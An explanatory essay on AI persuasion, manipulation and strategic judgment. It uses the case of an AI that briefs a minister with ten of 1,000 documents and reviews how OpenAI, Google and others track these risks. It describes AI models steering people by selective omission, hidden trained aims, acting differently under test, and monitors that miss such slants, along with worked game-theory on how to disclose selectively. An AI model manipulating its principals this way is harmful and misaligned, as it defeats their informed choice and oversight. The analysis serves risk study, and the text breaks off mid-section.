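# Persuasion and strategic judgment as tracked AI capabilities, and the risk of an AI that chooses what people see

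## What persuasion, manipulation and strategic judgment mean here

Persuasion and strategic judgment are two AI abilities that some developers and regulators track because they think a system strong in either could contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Strategic judgment is the ability to foresee how a situation with other actors will develop and to choose well in it under uncertainty. A related risk arises when an AI system reads on someone's behalf, because it decides what that person sees and can steer a decision through that selection, without eloquence or false statements.

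A minister might have one afternoon to decide whether to lease her country's main container port to a foreign company for thirty years. The file contains 1,000 documents, including cost estimates, legal opinions, letters from the dock unions and reports on the company's other ports. An AI system reads them all and shows her ten. The minister is the decision-maker, the person who acts on what reaches her. The AI is the informer, a person or system that sees more than the decision-maker does and chooses what to pass on. Civil servants and newspaper editors have always been informers in this sense.

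The AI gets from 1,000 documents to ten by selection, which means choosing what to look for, include, rank first, stress or leave out, without stating anything false. Suppose 700 of the documents favour the lease and 300 weigh against it. The AI could show the minister ten in favour or ten against, and every sentence in either briefing would be true. She sees one of about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten documents.

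### Persuasion, rational persuasion, manipulation, deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws on moral philosophy to define different kinds of influence, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment based on those definitions. Coercion influences people through incentives they cannot resist, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of their circumstances. Persuasion leaves people able, at least in theory, to resist.

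Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. An example is a memo telling the minister that the company's last three ports lost money, with the accounts attached. Akbulut and colleagues add that the persuader's goals are transparent and the attempt succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person thinks it through.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's reasoning. An AI would be manipulating the minister if it told her that her colleagues would think her a coward unless she signed tonight. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, such as showing her a forged valuation of the port. Manipulation doesn't need deception, because a guilt trip can work without giving someone any false beliefs.

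Other writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve it for rational persuasion and call the wider category "influence". Readers who use the narrower definition may therefore take a finding that a model is "highly persuasive" as praise. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that most real conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

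Philosophers haven't settled what manipulation is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has awkward cases. Nagging, for example, is done openly, yet most people would call it manipulative. A minority of philosophers conclude that no definition will ever cover every use of the word.

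### Where a true but one-sided briefing falls

The ten documents in the port case are all accurate and all favour the lease. On its face, giving them to the minister is rational persuasion, because they contain relevant facts that she can examine and that hold up when she does. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but that person cannot know whether the child is allergic to an ingredient. They count this as rational persuasion that can still do harm, because the person's information is incomplete. The port case differs in that the informer has read the equivalent of the allergy report and not passed it on to the minister, which seems to matter a lot.

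If the AI labels the ten documents "the strongest case for the lease", the minister knows she is seeing one side's case. If it labels them "the ten most important documents", she will wrongly infer that the file leans overwhelmingly towards the lease. If the AI caused this belief deliberately, the briefing fits the definition of deception, even though nobody could find a false sentence in it. If the AI gives no label, she will probably assume that the documents are the ten most important.

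Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define manipulation as hidden influence, and an influence is hidden when it defeats the assumptions on which people normally rely. In their example, your friends know that you worry about your weight and secretly agree to post true articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You decide not to drink, which you'd agree is the better choice. On this account, your friends have still manipulated you, because you never knew that anyone was trying to influence you. By that test, a slanted briefing manipulates the minister even if the lease is a good idea. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), also includes exploiting a person's vulnerabilities in the definition. For the briefing to meet that definition, not having read the file would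 have to count as a vulnerability, and *Online Manipulation* does describe a lack of perfect information as one.

The other theories give different answers about the minister's case. Theories based on bypassing reason or on pressure don't count it as manipulation, because she reasons consciously from start to finish, so nothing bypasses her reason in the strict sense, and nobody pressures her. One version of the trickery theory does count it, because it treats misdirected attention as a fault even when no false belief results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that even a purely informational label might be manipulative because of which information it presents.

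Somebody has to leave out 990 documents, but that doesn't justify leaving documents out with a purpose. The encyclopedia makes the same point about "nudges" (small changes in how someone presents a choice), which are also defended as unavoidable. Passengers in a packed subway car are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

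Purpose is hard to establish when the informer is a machine. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to stay hidden, but a ranking algorithm that has merely learned which documents ministers like to open may have no intentions at all. Some philosophers drop intent from the definition, some say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, and some ask whether the designer took enough care. None of these answers is generally accepted. It seems wiser to call the act selection, which anyone can establish by comparing the briefing with the file, and to treat manipulation as a further question about what the minister assumed and what the informer, or whoever was behind it, was trying to achieve.

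### The choices an informer makes

Selection is really several choices, and they differ in how much the decision-maker can see of them.

| Choice | In the port case | What the minister could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to search for | The AI gathers reports on lease revenue and never looks for reports on lease disputes | Nothing; the missing reports never enter the file |
| What to include | The company's annual report makes the ten, the auditor's letter doesn't | Nothing, unless she already knows of the letter |
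| What to rank first | The revenue forecast comes first and the legal opinion ninth | The order, though not the reason for it |
| What to stress | The summary gives two paragraphs to new jobs and half a line to the penalty for ending the lease early | The proportions, if she reads the originals |
| When to pass it on | A warning about strikes arrives the day after the cabinet votes | The date, too late |
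| What to omit | The summary keeps the forecast and drops the condition "if trade grows by 4% a year" | Nothing, unless she opens the original |

An omission is harder for a sceptic to catch than a lie, because it gives her no specific claim to check. She would have to read the whole file to find it, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Spot checks don't help much. If a single document among the 990 she hasn't seen would change her mind, and she reads 50 of them at random, she has about a 5% chance of finding it. And if the search that gathered the documents was slanted, she could read all 1,000 and learn nothing about the slant.

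### Foreseeing, choosing and carrying out

The company, the unions, a rival port down the coast and the opposition party will all respond to what the minister does. Strategic judgment in such a setting has three parts, and a person or a machine can be good at one and poor at another.

Foreseeing means working out how the others will move: that the company will raise its fees once the rival port closes, say, or that the dockers will strike before the election. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) treats this as a skill to test in its own right and asks whether AI can outperform humans at it. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.)

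The next step is to choose, and a good forecast doesn't determine the choice. If the chance of a strike is 30%, the minister still has to weigh a thirty-year lease against a ten-year one with a break clause, or against no lease. She may choose well and be unlucky, which is one reason judgment is so hard to grade from outcomes.

Carrying out the plan means bargaining, getting the announcements in the right order, and adjusting when the dockers walk out a month early. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that existing tests mostly miss this part because they treat reasoning as a single attempt and overlook opponents, time limits and execution under pressure. Their benchmark has models compete in one-on-one, zero-sum contests, some turn-based and some in real time.

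People disagree about how much weight to put on execution. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for AI agents that beat the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, the kind of skill that leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen have. A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop with little money could do little damage, however skilled it was. The objection is fair, but it doesn't cover an AI that informs a minister, which needs no money or army because the minister carries out the plan. If she never sees the strike warning, she will also forecast badly, however well she reasons.

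### Three sources of harm

The same ability can do damage through quite different people, or through no person at all.

A user may manipulate other people with an AI's help. The company's lobbyist could have a model write a thousand letters to the minister, each in the voice of a different worried citizen. Akbulut and colleagues test the model as the manipulator, and don't assess its use as a tool for producing manipulative material.

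An owner or operator may decide what the AI shows. Whoever supplies the minister's reading assistant can give it a standing instruction to favour the lease, and she will never see that instruction. It could look as innocent as "promote foreign investment".

Or the system may have acquired aims in training that nobody chose and perhaps nobody knows about. If training rewarded briefings that ministers rated highly, the system may have learned to show ministers what they already believe. A more worrying system would prefer some outcome in the world and pick documents to bring it about.

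The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The operator with an undisclosed preference is harder to classify, because he may break no law and think of himself as running a business. The minister sees ten documents either way and can't tell whether the slant came from the operator or from training. The remedies are very different, because an auditor can demand to read an operator's instructions, while an aim is harder to identify in a trained network.

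### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A dangerous-capability evaluation, usually run before release, tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Developers tie these tests to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A related measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with the AI than with the best tools available without it. For the minister, the comparison is with her civil servants and a good search engine. Persuasion and strategic judgment are also dual use, meaning that the same ability serves helpful and harmful ends. For example, an AI that can find the ten documents the minister most needs can probably also find the ten most likely to sway her.

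Asking whether a model is manipulative can mean asking about its capability, propensity or efficacy. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to manipulate. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative means, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with it. A model could be able to manipulate people but rarely do it, or try constantly and convince nobody. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, which is a good reason to measure both. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so low propensity in a pre-release test may not carry over to real use.

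The way Akbulut and colleagues turn these ideas into numbers matters for selection. Their propensity figure is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- sowing doubt about the person's surroundings
- sowing doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

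Leaving something out is not on the list, so an informer that worked by omission alone would score zero.

Their efficacy figure is an odds ratio. It divides the odds that people change their minds, or act, after talking with the model by the odds for a control group that read a set of cards instead. If 30% shifted after the conversation and 20% after the cards, the ratio would be about 1.7. But the cards were one-sided too, and in the public-policy version all six argued in the same direction. The ratio therefore measures only the effect of a conversation with the model beyond the effect of reading one-sided facts.

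## What developers and regulators track, and their stated reasons

In May 2023, a group of 21 researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, listed nine dangerous capabilities that they wanted developers to test for in new AI models. The list, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), includes persuasion and manipulation, deception, political strategy and long-horizon planning, as well as hacking and weapons acquisition.

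"Model evaluation for extreme risks" describes a persuasive model as one that can shape people's beliefs (even towards falsehoods), promote a chosen narrative, and get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Political strategy is the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and use influence among many other actors. The paper suggests that a model might show this ability by scoring well in forecasting competitions about world affairs. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to obstacles or adversaries, and doing so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. Together, political strategy and long-horizon planning come close to strategic judgment.

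One of their reasons is that training produces abilities nobody aimed for, so a company could build a skilled manipulator by accident. A person might then misuse the model, or the model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Shevlane and colleagues propose a deliberately pessimistic rule, under which a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They also expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, which helps explain why the list includes planning, even though planning is harmless by itself.

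They use "extreme harm" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They also count severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, or publics and governments losing power on a wide scale. Whether such political harm should count matters a great deal for persuasion.

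They left generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off the list, though they acknowledge that these may be relevant to the risks. The AI informer in the port case needs little beyond these two abilities.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that might be too dangerous to develop or release (OpenAI, 2023). The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The persuasion category covered both fixed text and conversation. It also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets).

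It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could replace. Strong persuasion, such as one-to-one campaigning or a highly polished podcast, normally takes a lot of work, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

| Level | The model persuades about as well as | Why OpenAI chose this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect |
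| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalists, political campaigns and scammers, like a huge, cheap workforce of moderate skill |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nobody; it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

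Under these grades, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. A model with the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent" would therefore have stayed inside the company unless safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative, and it's hard to see how a study with a few hundred volunteers could test for that level of persuasion.

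The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a list of Research Categories for abilities that don't qualify for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to that list, but not persuasion.

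### Applying the five criteria to persuasion

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. To explain why it dropped persuasion, OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm and said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not discuss each criterion separately.

To be plausible, a risk needs an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI itself had described several such paths involving elections and the control of states. A path to mass death needs more steps, such as a model persuading a defence minister to escalate a border dispute. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, because the path can be far from certain and still be plausible.

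It's more doubtful that persuasion meets OpenAI's measurability criterion, which calls for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure whether volunteers change their minds after a conversation, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but it's much less clear that a shift among volunteers predicts whether a general will be persuaded. Difficulty of measurement can't by itself explain why persuasion is on neither list, because OpenAI kept nuclear capabilities as a Research Category while saying that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

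The severity criterion is probably the main reason OpenAI doesn't track persuasion. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A stolen election that causes no deaths or economic damage doesn't count. It could count under Shevlane and colleagues' definition, which includes political disruption. Much of the disagreement about persuasion is therefore about which harms belong in the framework, and better experiments wouldn't settle that.

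OpenAI counts a risk as net new only if the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021. Persuasion can qualify even though propaganda and fraud are ancient, because OpenAI counts an old outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new kind of actor or at a new cost. One person holding a million tailored conversations at once would be new in this sense. In 2023, OpenAI gave low cost as its reason for worrying about persuasion.

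Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass persuasion mostly doesn't meet this criterion, because opinions move slowly, journalists can expose a campaign, and people can change their minds back. Persuading one powerful person can meet it. The minister can sign a thirty-year port lease in an afternoon, and learning about the missing documents a month later doesn't cancel her signature. The lease falls far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it, but an order to mobilise an army might not.

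OpenAI's exclusion is thus easier to defend for campaigns aimed at the public than for pressure on someone who can order something irreversible.

### What OpenAI does instead, and the dispute over it

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, describes the alternatives. The company relies on its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It mentions its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops ways of recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

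Provenance records help a reader spot a fabricated photograph, but the minister can't use them to learn about the 990 documents she didn't get. Investigators can shut down an influence operation after it has started, once they notice it. The Model Spec addresses propensity, so it matters most when the model follows it and nobody has found a way around it. Unlike the 2023 rules, none of these measures gives OpenAI a persuasion score that would delay a release.

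Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach to persuasion. He thought it might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing work. Fortune presented him among the critics, though his comments seem more descriptive than critical.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the company's argument. It called the argument logically coherent but strategically unconvincing, and recommended bringing persuasion back as a Research Category at least.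 A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy isn't strong evidence, but the recommendation is sensible, because Research Categories are by definition abilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking. Failing to meet those criteria therefore can't be the reason for leaving persuasion off that list too. OpenAI would have to argue that persuasion has no real potential to contribute to severe harm, a much stronger claim than the one it made.

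Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for a model near the Critical level. For a model that writes decent op-eds, OpenAI's preference for monitoring and public defences looks reasonable. The disagreement depends on whether models would progress from writing decent op-eds to near Critical slowly enough for those defences to keep up, and a company that doesn't measure persuasion before each release would find that hard to tell.

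Parts of the old category survive under other names. "Long-range Autonomy", a Research Category, includes successful social engineering when a model needs it to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. "Undermining Safeguards" includes a model's deception of the people who are supposed to control it. Neither category covers a lobbyist who uses a model to sway a minister.

### The rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

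In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, citing the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement does not mention persuasion.

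News coverage described the change in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* linked it to Astra's hacking ability and the new monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) cited growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks to pursue broader goals, especially with safeguards lowered.

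In August, OpenAI mentioned deception as a form of misaligned behaviour in its own models and proposed training them to be more honest about their actions and limits. Its new monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It would probably not detect an assistant that left the auditor's letter out of the minister's briefing without saying so. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development, training without live internet access, and stricter demands for evidence of alignment. These measures may make models safer in general, but the announcements do not reverse the April 2025 decision.

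### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, added a harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if, as people interact with it, its manipulative capabilities can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in more harm, on a severe scale, than would occur in a world without generative AI.

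That standard is demanding because the effect must be both systematic and high-stakes. It would exclude a model that reliably shifted people's views on school uniforms, where the stakes are low, and one that only occasionally talked an investor into a terrible decision.

Google labels the threshold "exploratory". It says research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and warns that both the threshold and its assessment may change substantially. Google still runs early-warning tests against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have its governance body approve any external release. For misuse risks like this one, purely internal use doesn't need that approval.

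Google also recommends security level 2+ for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. This level starts from the second level of a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google's reasons for not going higher are that harm from manipulation unfolds more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. On that view, expensive security would hold back innovation too much for the harm it prevented.

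In version 3.1, Google recommends the same level 2+ for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, so it is not ranking manipulation below bioweapons. Its reasons for those two thresholds are different. It expects that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model from a well-protected company, and that automated defences will blunt cyberattacks. Only the thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research get level 3 or 4.

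The same version does treat manipulation more lightly elsewhere. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons and one for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation.

Google's two reasons resemble OpenAI's case for leaving persuasion to society, but Google concluded that it should keep a threshold with moderate security, while OpenAI concluded that it needed no threshold. Both arguments rely on someone noticing the manipulation. A slanted private briefing is harder to notice than a deceptive advertising campaign, because journalists can find the advertisements, while the briefing may consist of ten accurate documents seen by one person.

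### What the law brought back

Regulation has since led OpenAI to include manipulation in a framework again. In May 2026, the company announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The new framework covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework, which does not include manipulation, remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach.

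The same four categories appear in a template for a developer's safety framework by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The template counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. A corrupted election fits that definition even if nobody dies. OpenAI's governance framework lists more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident as one kind of severe harm among others.

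OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. Before release, it estimates how likely and how severe the other harms are, but it says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

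A laboratory test of a model captures none of the accounts, audiences and money that an influence operation depends on, which is some reason to rely on monitoring. But monitoring works best when misuse looks unusual. A request to summarise a file for a minister looks like ordinary office work, so a monitor would have to compare the summary with the file to see what was left out.

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for the five criteria that persuasion did not meet. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, tests for persuasion. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which models try to change the opinions or decisions of human participants, and others in which one model plays an influencer and another plays a voter over several turns. The laboratory also examines related abilities, including empathy, flattery and whether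 people can tell the model's replies from a human's.

### Which documents track strategic judgment

Persuasion at least has a name in most of these documents. Strategic judgment mostly appears in pieces, inside categories with another purpose.

| Document | Closest entry | What the entry is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Political strategy; long-horizon planning | Gaining influence among many actors, and adapting plans to adversaries |
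| OpenAI, 2023 | Model autonomy | Completing chains of actions, acquiring resources, surviving without human help |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Long-range Autonomy (research only) | Carrying out a severe attack without human direction |
| Google, 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness | Reasoning well enough to get round basic oversight |
| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | Loss of control | Completing complex projects and escaping detection |

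Only the 2023 list treats skill in political contests as a danger in its own right, and it is a non-binding research proposal. The developers' entries concern an AI that acts for itself. None sets a threshold for an AI that tells a human how rivals will respond and what to do, although such an AI might be just as useful to an aspiring autocrat. Google expects its assessments to involve general abilities such as agency and reasoning, but as contributors to other risks.

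The omission of strategic judgment is understandable. Hospital directors and trade negotiators have legitimate uses for good strategic advice, and a threshold for it would be hard to separate from one for general competence. OpenAI also looks for tests that closely track severe harm, and a forecasting score is only distantly related to the risk of a coup.

### Whether any definition covers selection

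None of the capability definitions in these documents mentions steering people by selecting what they see, though some could cover it more easily than others. OpenAI's 2023 category was about content that a model generates, and an assistant that forwards ten existing documents to a minister generates almost none, even if it changes the minister's mind. The Shanghai tests measure dialogue. OpenAI's phrase "strategic distortion" is broad enough to include a slanted briefing, but every example given with it is a campaign.

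Google's wording is more likely to cover the minister's case, because she does interact with her reading assistant, and the threshold concerns changes in beliefs and behaviour and doesn't require the model to argue or lie. But the wording includes "manipulative", and philosophers disagree about whether a true but one-sided briefing is manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues describe something similar to selection when they include keeping track of what to withhold in their definition of deception, but there the purpose is to maintain a lie, and the port assistant has no lie to maintain.

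The clearest rule against selection is in OpenAI's Model Spec, which is not a capability threshold. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version prohibits steering people by selective emphasis. That version also forbids developers who build on OpenAI's models to present an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and OpenAI may cut off developers who break its policies. The supplier who tells the minister's assistant to "promote foreign investment" without telling her is an example of such a developer.

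OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include honesty and transparency, and human agency. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI conceded that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

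## What theory says an informer can do with true statements alone

A rule against selective emphasis, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, matters only if selective emphasis works. It plainly works on someone who suspects nothing. For more than forty years, economists have studied a harder case, in which the decision-maker knows that the informer wants something and reasons about it without error. In some of their models the informer gains nothing by choosing which evidence to show, and in others he gains a great deal, depending mostly on what the decision-maker knows about the evidence she hasn't seen.

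### Why silence can give the informer away

Suppose engineers have graded the port company's other ports from 1 (dreadful) to 5 (excellent), with each grade equally likely. The company's agent has the report and wants the minister to think as well of the company as possible. He can show her the report or withhold it, but he can't forge it, and she knows all of this.

If the minister took silence to mean nothing, she would assume the average grade, 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it, so silence must mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Now an agent with a 3 does better by showing it, which leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. So an agent with a 2 shows it as well. Only an agent with a 1 stays silent, so the minister knows that silence means a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

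Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) makes the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who truthfully says "there are at least six apples in the box" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves that a salesman with many pieces of data also gains nothing by withholding any. He can always reveal everything, so he never leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than his evidence supports. If some salesmen left buyers with a higher opinion than the evidence supports, buyers would be too optimistic on average, which can't happen if they reason correctly.

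The conditions are strict. Grossman assumes that a claim costs almost nothing to make or to check, which fails in his example of a doctor whose research on ulcers would take a patient four years of medical school to appreciate. He shows that where buyers can't check quality, a warranty can reveal it, since a seller who offers less than full cover shows that his product is worse. Milgrom points out that his own model also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The minister can check each of the ten documents her AI shows her, but she can't check that it has reported everything it knows without reading the other 990.

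### When silence could be innocent

Unravelling stops if the informer might have had nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Its answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any. Managers then publish good news and withhold bad news, because investors can't tell those who are withholding it from those who know nothing.

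In the port case, suppose there is a 50% chance that the engineers never finished their report. If the agent hides grades 1 and 2, the minister meets silence 70% of the time, and the average grade behind it is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.57.

The pattern is stable because an agent with a 3 still does better by showing it, and an agent with a 2 does better by hiding it. The minister allows for the agent's motives and her ratings are right on average, yet she treats a company with a grade of 1 as a 2.57. An honest agent with no report loses out, because she marks him down from 3 to the same 2.57. Even if there is only a 10% chance that no report exists, an agent with a 1 gains by hiding it, because she then rates the company at about 1.7.

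An informer in this position can later reveal that he was withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn some bad news for themselves. If the manager then produces information proving that things aren't as bad as they feared, the investors can infer that he had it all along.

The minister may also not think about what silence means. If she keeps assuming that an unreported company has a grade of 3, the agent can safely hide every 1 and 2, and the companies it hides will average 1.5. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a paper on companies' earnings forecasts, models investors who read silence as better news than it is. This reduces the pressure to disclose, so companies disclose less. Careless readers may therefore hurt careful readers too, because they lead informers to disclose less to everyone.

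Silence is especially hard to interpret when an AI both searches for information and chooses what to report. If its briefing doesn't mention strikes at the company's other ports, the AI may have looked and found none, never looked, or found several and left them out.

### Three favourable findings out of ten

Most briefings contain some information, so the decision-maker has to interpret a selection rather than silence. For example, a plan might be equally likely to be good or bad, with ten independent findings about it. Each finding is favourable with probability 0.6 if the plan is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The informer sees all ten and shows the decision-maker three favourable ones.

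If she assumes the three were chosen at random, each one multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5³ = 3.375. She started at even odds, so she now puts the chance that the plan is good at 3.375 ÷ 4.375, or 77%.

Now suppose she knows that the informer looked through ten findings for three good ones. All she has learned is that at least three of the ten were favourable. The chance of fewer than three is

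- if the plan is good: 0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ + 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.012
- if the plan is bad: 0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.167

The informer can therefore report three favourable findings 98.8% of the time when the plan is good and 83.3% of the time when it is bad. The odds that the plan is good rise by a factor of only 0.988 ÷ 0.833, or 1.19, so reading three accurate, favourable findings moves her estimate only from 50% to 54%.

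The 54% holds only if she can take in no more than three findings. In one version of Milgrom's sales model, the buyer can likewise absorb only *k* of the *N* findings, and the salesman shows the *k* best. If she had time for all ten, and the informer knew it, he would have shown every favourable finding he had. By the same unravelling argument as before, she could infer from his stopping at three that the other seven were unfavourable, and she should lower her estimate to 16%.

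So the same three documents can justify a belief of 77%, 54% or 16%, and she can't tell which from the documents alone. With the cap in place, she would also need to know the size of the pool.

| Findings the informer chose from | Chance of finding three favourable, good plan | Chance, bad plan | What the reader should believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68% |
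| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50% |

An informer with twenty findings to choose from can nearly always find three good ones, whatever the truth. The minister's AI picks ten documents from 1,000, so she learns essentially nothing from ten favourable documents if she knows it was looking for favourable ones.

### Whether picking the best always destroys information

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a hand-picked sample can be worth more than a random one. They compare an evaluator who sees *n* random results with one who sees the *n* highest of a larger number *k*, and who knows *k* and allows for the selection. Which of them decides better depends on the noise, the random error in each result.

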